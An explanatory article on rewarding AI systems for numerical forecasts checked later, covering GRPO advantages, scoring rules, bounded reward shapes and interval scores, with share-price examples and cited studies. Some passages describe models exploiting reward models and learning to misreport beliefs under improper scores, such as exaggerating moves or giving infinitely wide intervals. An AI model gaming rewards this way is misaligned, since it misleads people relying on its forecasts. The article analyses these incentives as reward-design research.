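# Rewarding an AI for a Numerical Forecast That Can Only Be Checked Later

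## The task: forecast now, check later, reward by closeness

An AI system can learn to forecast from the results of its own forecasts. It predicts a number that nobody can observe yet, called the *target quantity*, such as a company's share price in three months. When the true figure comes out, a program records it as the *realised value* and computes a reward, which is larger the closer the forecast was to that value. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make answers like the well-rewarded ones more likely.

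Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described this arrangement in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They wanted to get useful answers safely from an "oracle", a powerful AI that can only answer questions, so they needed a way to reward correct answers without a person reading them. In their example, the oracle forecasts a company's stock price three months ahead. An automatic system stores the forecast, tracks the price through a source the designers chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came, measured for example by squared error. The system does this only on the rare occasions when no human sees the answer, as a precaution against forecasts that change the outcome. The oracle was hypothetical, but since 2025 several groups have trained real language models on delayed outcomes.

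### One question from start to finish

An invented company's share trades at 100 dollars on 2 March, and a language model is asked what the share's official closing price will be on 2 June, in dollars, according to the exchange. The question must include the date and the source because the program that checks the answer has no other information to work from. The *resolution* of the question is the determination of the realised value from a named source, by a rule that everyone knows in advance. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise defines the task as one in which the query specifies the target, the horizon or resolution rule, and the form of the answer, and the forecaster may use only information from before the forecast is made.

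The model perhaps searches the web, reasons in writing for a page or two, and ends with "103 dollars". A single number like this is a *point forecast*. The question could instead have asked for a *predictive distribution*, meaning probabilities for all the prices the share might reach. Software stores the whole answer with its date until the forecast can be checked three months later.

On 2 June the share closes at 108 dollars. The program looks up this price and compares it with the forecast to compute a *score*, where higher is always better. The simplest score is the size of the miss with a minus sign, which is −5 for the forecast of 103. Other rules measure the miss relative to the actual value. *STReasoner* (2026) trains a language model to reason about time series. Its program extracts the predicted numbers from the answer and scores each as 1 minus its relative error, with a floor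 at 0. Under this rule the forecast of 103 would score about 0.95, and an answer with no valid number would score 0.

The *reward* is the number the training algorithm uses to update the model. It can be the score itself or the score with something added. *STReasoner*, for instance, adds a small bonus for answers that contain exactly as many numbers as the question asked for.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs such a chain every day. At 20:00 the system collects a batch of 500 questions whose answers should come out the next day. The model must search the web at least once before it answers, and the software saves everything the model did. At 20:30 the following evening, another program looks up the outcomes, fills in the missing rewards and sends the completed records to the training algorithm, with no human labeling. The lookup is the weak point. Over five days of observation,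 about 36% of the questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, because websites published late or events were postponed or cancelled. The system discards those questions, which wastes the computation spent on them.

The training questions in *FutureWorld* all have yes/no answers, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given day. Only the accompanying test asks for numbers, such as the price of hogs in yuan per kilogram. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic reports on a model that it trained with about 10,000 questions of the form "will this happen before that date?", and says it has begun training on numerical questions such as economic indicators. So the evidence that this method works comes mostly from forecasting the probabilities of events. The same method can be used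 to forecast a share price if the predictions are scored differently.

### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and draws each piece at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question produces a different answer each time. One sampled answer, reasoning included, is a *rollout*. The algorithm collects several rollouts on the same question: four in *FutureWorld*, eight at Mantic, sixteen in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model that did much to popularise this kind of training. Suppose that four rollouts on the share gave these forecasts, and that the reward is minus the miss in dollars:

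| Forecast on 2 March | Reward when the share closes at 108 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | −16 | −6.5 |
| 98 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 103 | −5 | +4.5 |
| 115 | −7 | +2.5 |

The average reward is −9.5. Subtracting it from each reward gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse a rollout did than the group average. For each rollout, the algorithm works out which small change to the model's weights would make that text more probable, multiplies the change by the advantage, and adds up the results. The model therefore becomes slightly more likely to give answers like 103 and 115, which have positive advantages, and slightly less likely to give answers like 92, which have negative ones.

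Without the subtraction, all four rewards would be negative, and the algorithm would make every answer less likely, even the best. Over very many samples, the updates would still average out to the right direction, because worse answers get pushed down harder, but individual updates would vary widely. Subtracting a baseline such as the average reward reduces that variance without changing the average direction of the updates (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, takes its baseline from a group of rollouts on the same question. In its standard form, it also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains that an answer becomes more likely if its reward beats the group's mean and less likely if it does not.

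The comparison is useful only when rollouts earn different rewards. In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, the model learns almost nothing from a question that every rollout solves or every rollout fails. Rewarding closeness largely avoids this problem. Mantic found that two rollouts almost never tied, because any difference between their stated probabilities produces a difference in reward. The same should hold for prices, provided the rollouts don't all settle on a round number like 100.

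Once the share has closed at 108, a trainer could use ordinary supervised learning, showing the model "108" as the right answer and having it imitate that. Rewarding a rollout instead also trains the searches and reasoning that led to the number, because the update applies to the entire rollout, and nobody has to write out example reasoning for the system to copy. However, the reward is a single figure given at the very end, so a rollout that came close through a bad argument has that argument reinforced too. Xu and colleagues list weak credit for the intermediate steps among the drawbacks of rewards that depend on outcomes alone.

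### No rater, but a late answer key

Much of the training behind chat assistants relies on human judgement. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost. It has no definitive correct answer, so people compare responses, and a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict which response they would prefer. But if the request is for the sum of all primes below 20, a program can check whether the answer is 77, so no rater or reward model is needed.

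The checkable kind of reward is also harder to cheat. DeepSeek's researchers used fixed rules to reward mathematics and code, and reserved learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, because they had seen models learn to exploit a reward model's faults in long training runs. In the last stage of training *DeepSeek-R1*, they used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

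A program can grade forecasts, as it can the primes, but the correct answer only becomes available after the model has responded. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability" for this reason. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) see an advantage in answers arriving later. "Time creates free supervision", they write, since events keep producing outcomes whether or not anyone pays for labels.

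Checking a forecast still takes some work, because someone has to establish what happened, and for many events that requires judgement. Turtel and colleagues use a separate language model that reads later news and decides whether the event occurred. This resolver has no access to the forecasts, and training does not change it, so the forecaster cannot influence its decisions, though its mistakes still add noise to the reward. Checking a closing price is simpler, which is one reason it makes a good example.

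### Three meanings of "hard to observe"

The share price on 2 June is *not yet observable*. Waiting solves this completely, because anyone can look up the price that day for almost nothing.

Other quantities can be observed only if someone spends money or effort to do so. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an AI whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tries the treatment whenever the answer is due for checking. Otherwise, there is no outcome to compare with the answer. Similarly, the number of defective units in the invented company's warehouse stays unknown until somebody pays for an inspection. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formalises this problem: at every step the learner decides whether to pay a fixed fee to see its reward, and it tries to maximise total reward minus total fees. It therefore makes sense for the learner to buy the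 observations that reveal most about the other rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also allows for rewards that the learner may never get to see, whatever it does.

Other quantities are *never observed directly*, such as a share's volatility, the typical size of its random price movements. The exchange records prices but not volatility. A share with low volatility and one with high volatility can both rise from 100 to 108 dollars, so the closing price is weak evidence of how volatile a share is. Analysts instead estimate volatility by adding up the squares of many short-term price changes, which gives the *realised variance*. Xu and colleagues describe a language-model system that forecasts this figure for the next day. A program can easily score such a forecast, but it rewards closeness to an estimate, so the model will learn to predict the estimate,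 including any faults it has.

### The belief behind the forecast

To work out what a given score trains the model to do, we need to know what the model believed when it answered. Suppose that on 2 March its belief about the price on 2 June is *lognormal*, meaning that the natural logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. The median price is 100 dollars, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.20. This corresponds to a volatility of about 40% a year, which is fairly high for a share. A move of one standard deviation up multiplies the price by 1.22, to 122 dollars, and a move of one standard deviation down divides it by 1.22, to 82 dollars. The belief is therefore symmetric in ratios but not in dollars, since the rise is 22 dollars and the fall is 18.

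A lopsided belief has more than one centre:

| Feature of the belief | Calculation | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 100 × e^(0.20²/2) | 102.0 |
| Mode | 100 × e^(−0.20²) | 96.1 |
| 90% interval | 100 × e^(±1.645 × 0.20) | 72 to 139 |

The *median* is the price with equal chances on either side. The *mean* is the average over all possible prices, each weighted by its probability. It lies above the median because a share can lose at most 100 dollars but can gain any amount, and rare large gains pull the average up. The price has only a 46% chance of ending above the mean. The *mode* is the most likely price, the peak of the curve. It lies below the median because a given percentage move covers fewer dollars at low prices than at high ones, so probability is denser at low prices. The 90% interval runs from 72 to 139 dollars, with a 5% chance that the price ends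 below it and a 5% chance that it ends above.

The belief here is skewed, so a model that honestly reports it as one number could answer 96.1 (the mode), 100 (the median) or 102.0 (the mean). If the belief were symmetric, these would be equal and "forecast" would be unambiguous. The question doesn't specify which of the three to give, so the choice depends on how the forecast is scored.

### Where the chain can fail

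So far we have assumed that the realised value is correct. Suppose that in May the company splits each share into two. The exchange then reports a close of 54 dollars for a share that would otherwise have closed at 108. A program that doesn't adjust for the split penalises the forecast of 103 for an error of 49 dollars. The difference between the recorded value and the true one is called *measurement error*.

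Even with a perfect record, there is still luck, or *outcome noise*, which is the part of the outcome that no forecaster could have foreseen. Under the belief above, a close of 95 dollars was at least as likely as one of 108. If it had happened, the advantages of the four rollouts would have been +5.5, +5.5, +0.5 and −11.5. The forecast of 92 would have gone from worst in the group to joint best, and the forecast of 115 from second best to worst, although nothing about 2 March would have changed. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) names noisy outcomes as one reason forecasting is hard for reinforcement learning.

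The other reason they give is that the reward is delayed. A model that makes a forecast in March can't learn from it until the outcome is known in June, whereas a model training on arithmetic gets its reward immediately and can try again.

Finally, the forecast may affect the price. If investors read that a capable AI expects 115 dollars, some will buy, and the share may rise towards 115 as a result. Armstrong and O'Rourke give this example of a self-fulfilling stock prediction. The program would score the forecast as close and give the model a high reward, even though the forecast had helped to bring about the price.

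## Scoring a single number: what each measure of closeness teaches the AI to report

"Reward closeness" is an incomplete instruction. A forecast of 103 dollars for a share that closes at 108 misses by 5 dollars, by 25 squared dollars or by 4.6%, and under a rule that pays only for landing within a dollar it is simply wrong. Each way of measuring the miss makes a different forecast the best one. The belief from the previous section, with its median of 100 dollars and its standard deviation of 0.20 in the logarithm, gives these results:

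| What the program measures | Feature of the belief that scores best | Best forecast in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 102.0 |
| Absolute error | Median | 100 |
| Pinball error set to 90% | Price with a 90% chance of ending below it | 129.2 |
| Absolute error ÷ realised price | Median, after giving low prices extra weight | 96.1 |
| Squared error ÷ squared realised price | Mean, after giving low prices even more weight | 94.2 |
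| Hit or miss, within a few cents | Mode | 96.1 |
| Hit or miss, within a small percentage | Mode of the logarithm, turned back into dollars | 100 |

The best forecast for a given belief is the one with the highest average score under that belief. If the best forecast is the same feature of the belief for every possible belief, the score is *consistent* for that feature. Gneiting (2009) set out the general theory in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* and objected to the common habit of asking for "a forecast" and then grading it by whatever measure is at hand. He argued that the forecaster should either know the measure beforehand or be asked for a specific feature.

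### Mean, median and quantile

If *o* is the forecast and *F* is the realised value, squared error gives the score −(*F* − *o*)². If the belief has mean *m*, the average squared error is (*o* − *m*)² plus the variance of the belief. The forecast doesn't affect the variance, so the model minimises the average squared error by reporting *m*, which makes the first term zero. In the example, a forecast of 102.0 has an average squared error of 425, and a forecast of 100 has 429. The mean does better because squaring makes the penalty for a miss of 40 dollars sixteen times the penalty for a miss of 10, so the rare large gains raise the best forecast.

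Under absolute error, raising the forecast by one cent reduces the error by a cent if the price ends above the forecast and increases it by a cent if the price ends below. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as the price is more likely to end above it than below it, which is true until the forecast reaches the median. Because this depends only on which side of the forecast the price ends, and not on how far away, doubling the highest tenth of outcomes would raise the mean but leave the median at 100.

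*Pinball error* charges one rate per dollar when the price ends above the forecast and another when it ends below. Suppose the rates are 90 cents and 10 cents. Raising the forecast by a cent saves 0.9 cents if the price ends above it and costs 0.1 cents if the price ends below. The expected saving equals the expected cost at 129.2 dollars, where the price is nine times as likely to end below the forecast as above it. Other pairs of rates give other points of the belief, known as quantiles, and equal rates give the median. A trainer who wants a cautious lower figure can set the rates to 10 and 90 cents and get 77.4 dollars.

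### Why percentage errors reward low forecasts

Measuring error as a percentage of the actual price puts a 10-dollar share and a 1,000-dollar share on the same scale, but it can reward forecasts that are too low. Suppose a price will be either 50 or 150 dollars, with equal chances. A forecast of 100 is off by 100% if the price is 50 and by 33% if it is 150, for an average of 67%. A forecast of 50 is exactly right if the price is 50 and off by 67% if it is 150, for an average of 33%. Forecasting 50 instead of 100 therefore halves the expected error, even though the possible prices and their chances are the same.

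This happens because the error is divided by the realised price. A miss of a given size is penalised more when the price turns out low, so the model scores best by being close in those cases. A forecast that is too low also can't be more than 100% off, even if it is zero, whereas a forecast that is too high can be off by any percentage.

In the running example, dividing the error by F has the same effect as multiplying the probability of each price by 1/F. For a lognormal belief, this shifts the bell curve of the logarithm down by 0.20², or 0.04, so the median falls to 100 × e^(−0.04) = 96.1 dollars. (The mode of the original belief is also 96.1 dollars, but this match is specific to lognormal beliefs.) Squaring the percentage error lowers the best forecast further, to the average of 1/F divided by the average of 1/F², which is 100 × e^(−0.06) = 94.2 dollars. The rule used to train *STReasoner*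 is essentially an absolute percentage error, so with this belief it would also teach the AI to forecast about 96 dollars.

Dividing by the forecast instead of the realised price tilts the answer the other way, to 104.1 dollars for the absolute version.

Gneiting showed how far this can go with a simulated asset whose value averages about 1 but jumps around violently. A "statistician" knows the process and reports the true mean each day. An "optimist" always says 5 and a "pessimist" always says 0.05. These were their average errors over 100,000 days, where lower is better:

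| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician is the only one of the three with any knowledge, but wins only on squared error, the one measure for which the mean is the right report. The pessimist is slightly ahead on absolute error because the asset's distribution is lopsided, with a median less than half its mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the best number for each measure would score 0.86 on absolute error and 0.75 on error relative to the forecast, better than any of the three. For absolute percentage error, the best report would be almost zero every day. Yet in three of the four business surveys Gneiting collected, between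 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error.

Scoring the absolute difference of the logarithms, |ln F − ln o|, avoids the bias. This measure works across shares with different prices because it depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome, and the best forecast under it is the ordinary median, 100.

### A prize for a near hit

A hit-or-miss reward is 1 if the forecast lands within some tolerance of the actual price and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability that the price falls inside the band around the forecast, so the best forecast is the centre of the most probable band of that width. With a tolerance of a few cents, this is the peak of the curve, 96.1 dollars. A wider band includes more of the curve's long upper side, so the best forecast rises to 96.6 dollars with a tolerance of 10 dollars and 98.1 dollars with a tolerance of 20.

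If the tolerance is a percentage, the band is wider in dollars at high prices than at low ones. This exactly offsets the concentration of probability at low prices, so the best forecast is 100 dollars. The best forecasts under two rules that both reward being nearly right therefore differ by almost 4 dollars. Percentage tolerances can be useful in fields such as research on survival times. Gneiting reports that some statisticians in that field count a prediction of two months as reasonably accurate if death comes between one and four months later.

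### The family of scores for the mean

Squared error is one of many scores that are consistent for the mean. Armstrong and O'Rourke reward their oracle with the general formula

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o),

where g is any strictly convex function, meaning one whose curve bends upwards everywhere, and g′ is its slope. On average F equals m, so the average score is g(o) + (m − o) g′(o). This is the height, at the point m, of the straight line that touches the curve at o. Such a line lies below an upward-bending curve everywhere except where it touches. The average score is therefore highest when the line touches at m itself, which means reporting o = m.

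If g(o) = o², its slope is 2o, and the formula gives o² + 2o(F − o) = 2Fo − o², which equals F² − (F − o)². This is negative squared error plus F². The forecast cannot change F², so the extra term doesn't affect what the model should report. With a forecast of 103 and a close of 108, the formula gives 11,639, which is 108² minus 25.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild smoothness conditions, every score that is consistent for the mean has this form, apart from terms that depend only on F. He also showed that squared error is the only one of these scores that depends solely on the difference between forecast and outcome. Other choices of g can be more convenient. For example, setting g(o) = −ln o and adding ln F gives the score 1 + ln(F/o) − F/o. This score depends only on the ratio F/o, so it treats cheap and expensive shares alike. Unlike a percentage error, it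 still teaches the AI to report the mean, 102.0.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call these scores "proper scoring rules". Gneiting calls them "consistent for the mean" and reserves "proper" for scores that grade a whole distribution. The distinction is worth keeping because "proper" alone suggests that the score elicits the model's entire belief, when it elicits only the mean.

### Reward shapes that trainers use

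Squared error has no upper limit, so one extreme outcome can dominate a whole batch of training. Most trainers therefore convert the textbook errors into a bounded reward, usually between 0 and 1, which also changes which forecast earns the most reward on average. The table applies five common reward functions to the running example.

| Reward | Best forecast in dollars | Where it gives no signal | Effect of an extreme outcome |
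|---|---|---|---|
| Capped: falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 at a miss of 20 dollars | 97.0 | Among misses larger than 20 dollars | None |
| Decaying: a bell curve 10 dollars wide | 97.3 | Almost none among misses beyond 30 dollars | Almost none |
| Stepwise: full or partial prizes within set percentages | About 100 | Between one step and the next | None |
| Absolute error ÷ volatility estimated on 2 March | 100 | Nowhere | In proportion to the miss |
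| Direction only | Any price on the likelier side of 100 | Among forecasts on the same side | None |

A *capped* reward acts like absolute error inside the cap. With a cap of 20 dollars, the best forecast has as much probability in the 20 dollars above it as in the 20 dollars below it. Widening the cap moves the best forecast towards the median, to 98.8 dollars for a cap of 40. If the share closes at 130, the four rollouts from the previous section (92, 98, 103 and 115) miss by 38, 32, 27 and 15 dollars. Under the 20-dollar cap, the first three all earn 0, although 103 was 11 dollars closer than 92.

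Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, ran the most direct comparison of reward shapes. They trained language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to read New York transit alerts and predict how many minutes a disruption would last. The durations are extremely skewed, with a median of 13 minutes and a mean of 42.6 across 21,092 events. They compared three rewards: minus the absolute error, an all-or-nothing reward for a forecast within a set tolerance, and a partial-credit reward, 1 − (error/tolerance)^α, which falls from 1 for a perfect forecast to 0 at the edge of the tolerance and stays at 0 beyond it. A larger α makes the partial-credit reward flatter near a perfect forecast and steeper near the edge.

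The best model trained on the capped reward came within five minutes of the truth 47% of the time, against 35% for the best conventional regression, but its mean absolute error was higher, at 39.9 minutes against 30.9. Its squared error was even worse than that of always guessing the average duration in the training data, a guess that came within five minutes of the truth only 3% of the time. Theory predicts that a model with a narrow tolerance and a lopsided belief will favor the common short durations and make very large errors on the long ones. As expected, widening the tolerance in training from 10 to 30 minutes lowered the absolute error by 2.9% and the rate of five-minute hits by 11.3%.

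When Fang and colleagues replaced a capped reward (tolerance 30 minutes) with plain absolute error, the mean absolute error got 2.3% worse, even though the model was now training on exactly that measure. They had expected large unbounded errors to make the updates erratic, and that may be the reason, though the difference is small. The hit-or-miss reward did worst of the three, with 10.6% fewer forecasts within five minutes than the capped reward. It gives zero to a forecast that just misses the band as well as to an absurd one, so many groups of rollouts have no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

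*Decaying* rewards shrink as the miss grows but never quite reach zero. *RL as Regressor* (2025) uses the bell curve exp(−(F − o)²/2σ²), where σ sets the tolerance. This favours reporting the peak of the AI's belief after some blurring. A larger σ blurs the belief more and moves the best answer closer to the mean. With a σ of 10 dollars, a miss of 30 earns 0.011 and a miss of 40 earns 0.0003, so in practice misses this large provide no useful signal. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, get a similar shape by passing the mean squared error of a normalised series through the S-shaped function 2/(1 + e^(2 × error)). A perfect forecast earns 1, an error of 0.1 earns 0.90, and an error of 4 earns less than 0.001.

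Koa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis*, rewarded stock forecasts with the inverse of the squared error. If the model forecast a single price, a miss of one cent would earn 10,000 times as much as a miss of one dollar, and an exact hit would earn an infinite reward, so the model would do best by gambling on the most likely price. But they forecast ten days of prices at once, which makes near-perfect hits very rare. Their main model's mean squared error on scaled prices hardly moved in a first round of reinforcement learning (0.0949 to 0.0941), then fell to 0.0893 after the model imitated its own best reasoning, and to 0.0686 after a second round with the same reward. The experiment shows that training on this reward can work, but not whether squared error would have worked better, because they tried no other reward shape.

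*Stepwise* rewards come mostly from mathematics. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) gives the numerical answer one of four values, from −0.5 to 4.0, with partial credit for being within 10% of the truth. In *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025), models estimate numbers from chart images, and the reward falls smoothly from 1 to 0 with a tolerance of 2%. Both rewards suit tasks where a careful solver can get the number almost exactly right. The share in the example has only an 8% chance of ending within 2% of 100 dollars, so a reward that narrow would give even the best possible forecast zero more than nine times in ten.

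Dividing the error by *volatility* stops volatile shares from dominating the training. If the volatility estimate dates from 2 March, the divisor is constant for that question, so it doesn't change the best forecast. But a divisor measured afterwards can change it. Shares often become more volatile as they fall, so dividing by the volatility between March and June would shrink the errors on low outcomes and push the best forecast up, for the same reason that dividing by the price pushes it down.

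Changing the scale on which forecasts are scored also changes the best forecast. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) trains language models with a reward of minus the squared error, calculated after applying the same transformation to the forecast and the true value. If that transformation is the logarithm, the best forecast is the price whose logarithm equals the average logarithm of the possible prices, which here is 100 rather than 102.0. The paper makes a good case for numerical rewards in general. In ordinary text training, "101" and "200" can each be one token away from a true answer of "100", and the loss has no built-in way to treat "101" as nearly right.

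A trainer who wants some protection from outliers without a dead zone can use Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) derives the feature of a distribution that minimizes expected Huber loss when reported, and shows that the mean and the median are its limiting cases. In this example, the AI would report a number between 100 and 102.0 dollars.

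### Paying for the right direction

A reward for *direction only* ignores the size of the move. If the model assigns a higher probability to a rise than to a fall, forecasts of 101 and 180 dollars have the same expected reward. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* by multiplying a score for direction by a score for similarity of size. Their models search prices and news for companies in the S&P 500 and forecast the return over 1 to 126 trading days. A forecast of no change or in the wrong direction earns 0. A forecast in the right direction earns twice the smaller of the forecast and actual moves, divided by the sum of the two. If the share gains 5%, a forecast of +3% earns 0.75 and a forecast of +0.5% earns 0.18.

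Under this reward, a model with no idea which way the share will go does best by picking a side and predicting a large move. In the running example, a rise and a fall in the logarithm of the price are equally likely. The median forecast of 100 dollars is certain to earn nothing, while the average reward is highest at about 116 dollars or, equally, at about 86.

The results bear this out. Before training, the median ratio of the forecast's size to the size of the move that followed was 0.14 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.18 for the one with 30 billion. After training, the ratios were 0.79 and 0.86. Squared or absolute error would teach a model to make small forecasts, because most of a share's movement is unforeseeable, though Guo and colleagues treat the small forecasts as a weakness that training fixed. In the running example, the mean of the belief is 2% above today's price,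 while the share has an even chance of moving more than about 13% up or down. Someone who read the trained model's numbers as expected returns would badly overestimate how much of a share's movement it can predict.

The training added skill. On a scale of 0 to 100, the smaller model's score rose from 24.0 to 47.0 and the larger one's from 27.4 to 54.7, and the larger model called the direction correctly 78% of the time, up from 68%. Still, around four fifths of the gain came from the size of the forecasts. Multiplying all of the untrained smaller model's forecasts by one well-chosen constant, with no new information about any share, would have raised its score to 31.6, about a third of the improvement it got from training. The test questions were also unusually easy, because Guo and colleagues kept only cases where the evidence at the time supported the move that later happened. On all 412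 candidates from the final test period, the larger model scored 35.2, but the smaller one scored 25.9, less than the 28.3 of a simple rule that follows recent price trends. These scores don't measure whether the forecasts would make money, which would require a reward based on trading profit.

### When the choice hardly matters

One could argue that the choice of measure matters little in practice if the forecaster is good enough. If the model can predict the price to within a few cents, the mean, median and mode are nearly the same number, and any sensible reward will teach the model to report it.

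The choice of measure matters little when the belief is narrow. Leaving out the pinball error, the best forecasts in the first table run from 94.2 to 102.0 dollars, a gap of 7.8. The gap grows with the square of the belief's width. Over a single trading day, the standard deviation for the same share is about 0.025 instead of 0.20, and the gap is about 13 cents. The belief is similarly narrow when the AI reads a number off a chart. The choice also matters less when the belief is wide but symmetrical with a single peak, because its mean, median and mode coincide. Gneiting cites a theorem by the economist Clive Granger that, for such a belief, reporting this common centre is the best forecast under any score that depends only on the size of the miss and is best when the miss is zero.

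Better forecasting can't do much to narrow a belief about a share price three months ahead, because the width of that belief reflects the share's volatility, most of which nobody can foresee. Even an analyst brilliant enough to remove a tenth of the variance would reduce the gap only from 7.8 dollars to about 7. The analyst's insight might shift the forecast by only 2 or 3 dollars, so the choice of reward can easily move the number further than the knowledge does. For the transit delays, the mean is more than three times the median, so the choice of reward can more than triple the forecast.

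A stronger version of the objection is that the average squared error at 100 dollars is only 1% worse than at 102.0, so the pull toward 102.0 is weak and a model might need a great many resolved questions before its forecasts moved. This makes the difference between mean and median a minor concern in this example. It is no reason to worry less about rewards like the direction-and-size rule, under which honestly reporting the middle of the belief earns nothing.

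### What a single number cannot carry

No score can correctly reward a point forecast of the variance of the model's belief, which a trainer might want as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Suppose such a score existed. A model certain that the price will be 90 dollars would do best to report a variance of 0, and so would a model certain that it will be 110. If the model thinks 90 and 110 equally likely, its expected score for any report is the average of the scores that report would earn in the two certain cases. Reporting 0 is best in both cases, so it is still best here, even though the true variance is 100. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that the trainer can instead ask for two numbers, the mean of the price and the mean of its square. Each has a consistent score, and subtracting the square of the first from the second gives the variance.

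The same trick works for a popular measure of financial risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Gneiting proved that no consistent score exists for this measure alone. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that one does exist, under mild conditions, when the forecaster also reports the quantile at which those worst cases begin.

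Training can also shrink the spread of a model's rollouts on one question, which could otherwise serve as a rough measure of its uncertainty. This happens when each rollout is rewarded separately, because the same number is then the best answer for all of them. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, where the true value is 5 and three rollouts predict 3, 4 and 8. Squared error penalises the 8 most heavily, although it is the only prediction to suggest that the value might be above 4.

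They used minus the squared error as a baseline reward on code and chemistry problems, where the model predicts quantities such as a program's running time or a molecule's solubility. This reward performed about as well as ordinary supervised training, slightly better on some tasks and slightly worse on others. In predicting hydration free energy (the change in free energy when a molecule passes from gas into water), for example, its error was 2.56, against 2.76 for supervised training. A reward that graded all the rollouts on a question together, as one distribution, led to a lower error than either method on every real-world task they tried, even though they measured that error on a single number, the average of 32 samples.

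## Scoring a range or a whole distribution

Two models can both forecast a share price of 100 dollars, even though one puts almost all its probability between 90 and 110 and the other treats 75 or 135 as quite plausible. The forecast doesn't show this difference, and a reward based only on that number gives neither model an incentive to reveal it. To learn how certain the AI is, a trainer has to ask for more, such as a range, a few quantiles or a full predictive distribution, and then needs a way to score that answer against a single closing price.

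### Proper scores

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score for such answers as *proper* if a forecaster gets its highest expected score by reporting the distribution it believes in, and as *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Squared error applied to the mean of the reported distribution is proper but not strictly proper. Every distribution with a mean of 102.0 dollars gets the same score, including one that puts all its probability on that value, so the AI learns nothing about how wide its distribution should be.

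An improper score rewards the forecaster for reporting something other than its belief. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives a simple example in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The question is whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer of 1/6 scores 1/6 if it does and 5/6 if it doesn't, which averages 0.72. An answer of 5% averages 0.80, and 0% would average 0.83. The rule rewards rounding every probability to 0 or 1, even though it looks like a reward for accuracy. The equivalent rule for a share price would use the predicted density at the closing price as the score, and the best report would be a spike at the mode, 96.1 dollars, however unsure the AI was. Taking the logarithm of the probability fixes the rule for the die. The honest answer then averages −0.45, which is higher than the −0.54 for an answer of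 5%.

An interval's *coverage* is how often it contains the outcome. A trainer who wants 90% intervals might give a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. But an infinitely wide interval maximizes this reward because it never misses, as Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench*. Requiring coverage of exactly 90% doesn't help, because a model could give infinitely wide intervals on nine questions and an absurdly narrow one on the tenth.

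The natural fix is to penalize width, but a poorly chosen penalty can make things worse by rewarding the AI for giving a narrower interval when it is less certain. Suppose a hit earns 1 and each dollar of width subtracts 0.01. With the belief from the running example, the best interval is 76 to 122 dollars, which has a 76% chance of containing the price. If the share is twice as volatile, with a standard deviation of the logarithm of 0.40 instead of 0.20, the best interval shrinks to 73 to 100 dollars, which has only a 28% chance of containing the price. The interval shrinks because the price is now more spread out, so each extra dollar of width adds less to the chance of a hit, while the penalty per dollar stays the same.

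### The interval score

The *interval score*, which Robert Winkler described in 1972, also charges for width, but its penalty for a miss grows with the size of the miss. For a 90% interval from *l* to *u*, the cost is

(*u* − *l*) + 20 × (distance from the realised value to the nearer end, if it falls outside).

The reward is the negative of this loss. Papers differ on the sign convention. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most later work treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

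The AI's honest 90% interval for the share's closing price runs from 72 to 139 dollars. If the share closes at 100, the penalty is the interval's width, which is 67 for the honest interval and 20 for an overconfident interval of 90 to 110. If it closes at 150, which is 11 dollars above the honest interval and 40 above the narrow one, the penalties are 67 + 20 × 11 = 287 and 20 + 20 × 40 = 820. Given the AI's own beliefs about the price, the expected penalty is 85 for the honest interval and 183 for the narrow one. The narrow interval still gets the smaller penalty about 46% of the time, when the price ends between roughly 88 and 112.

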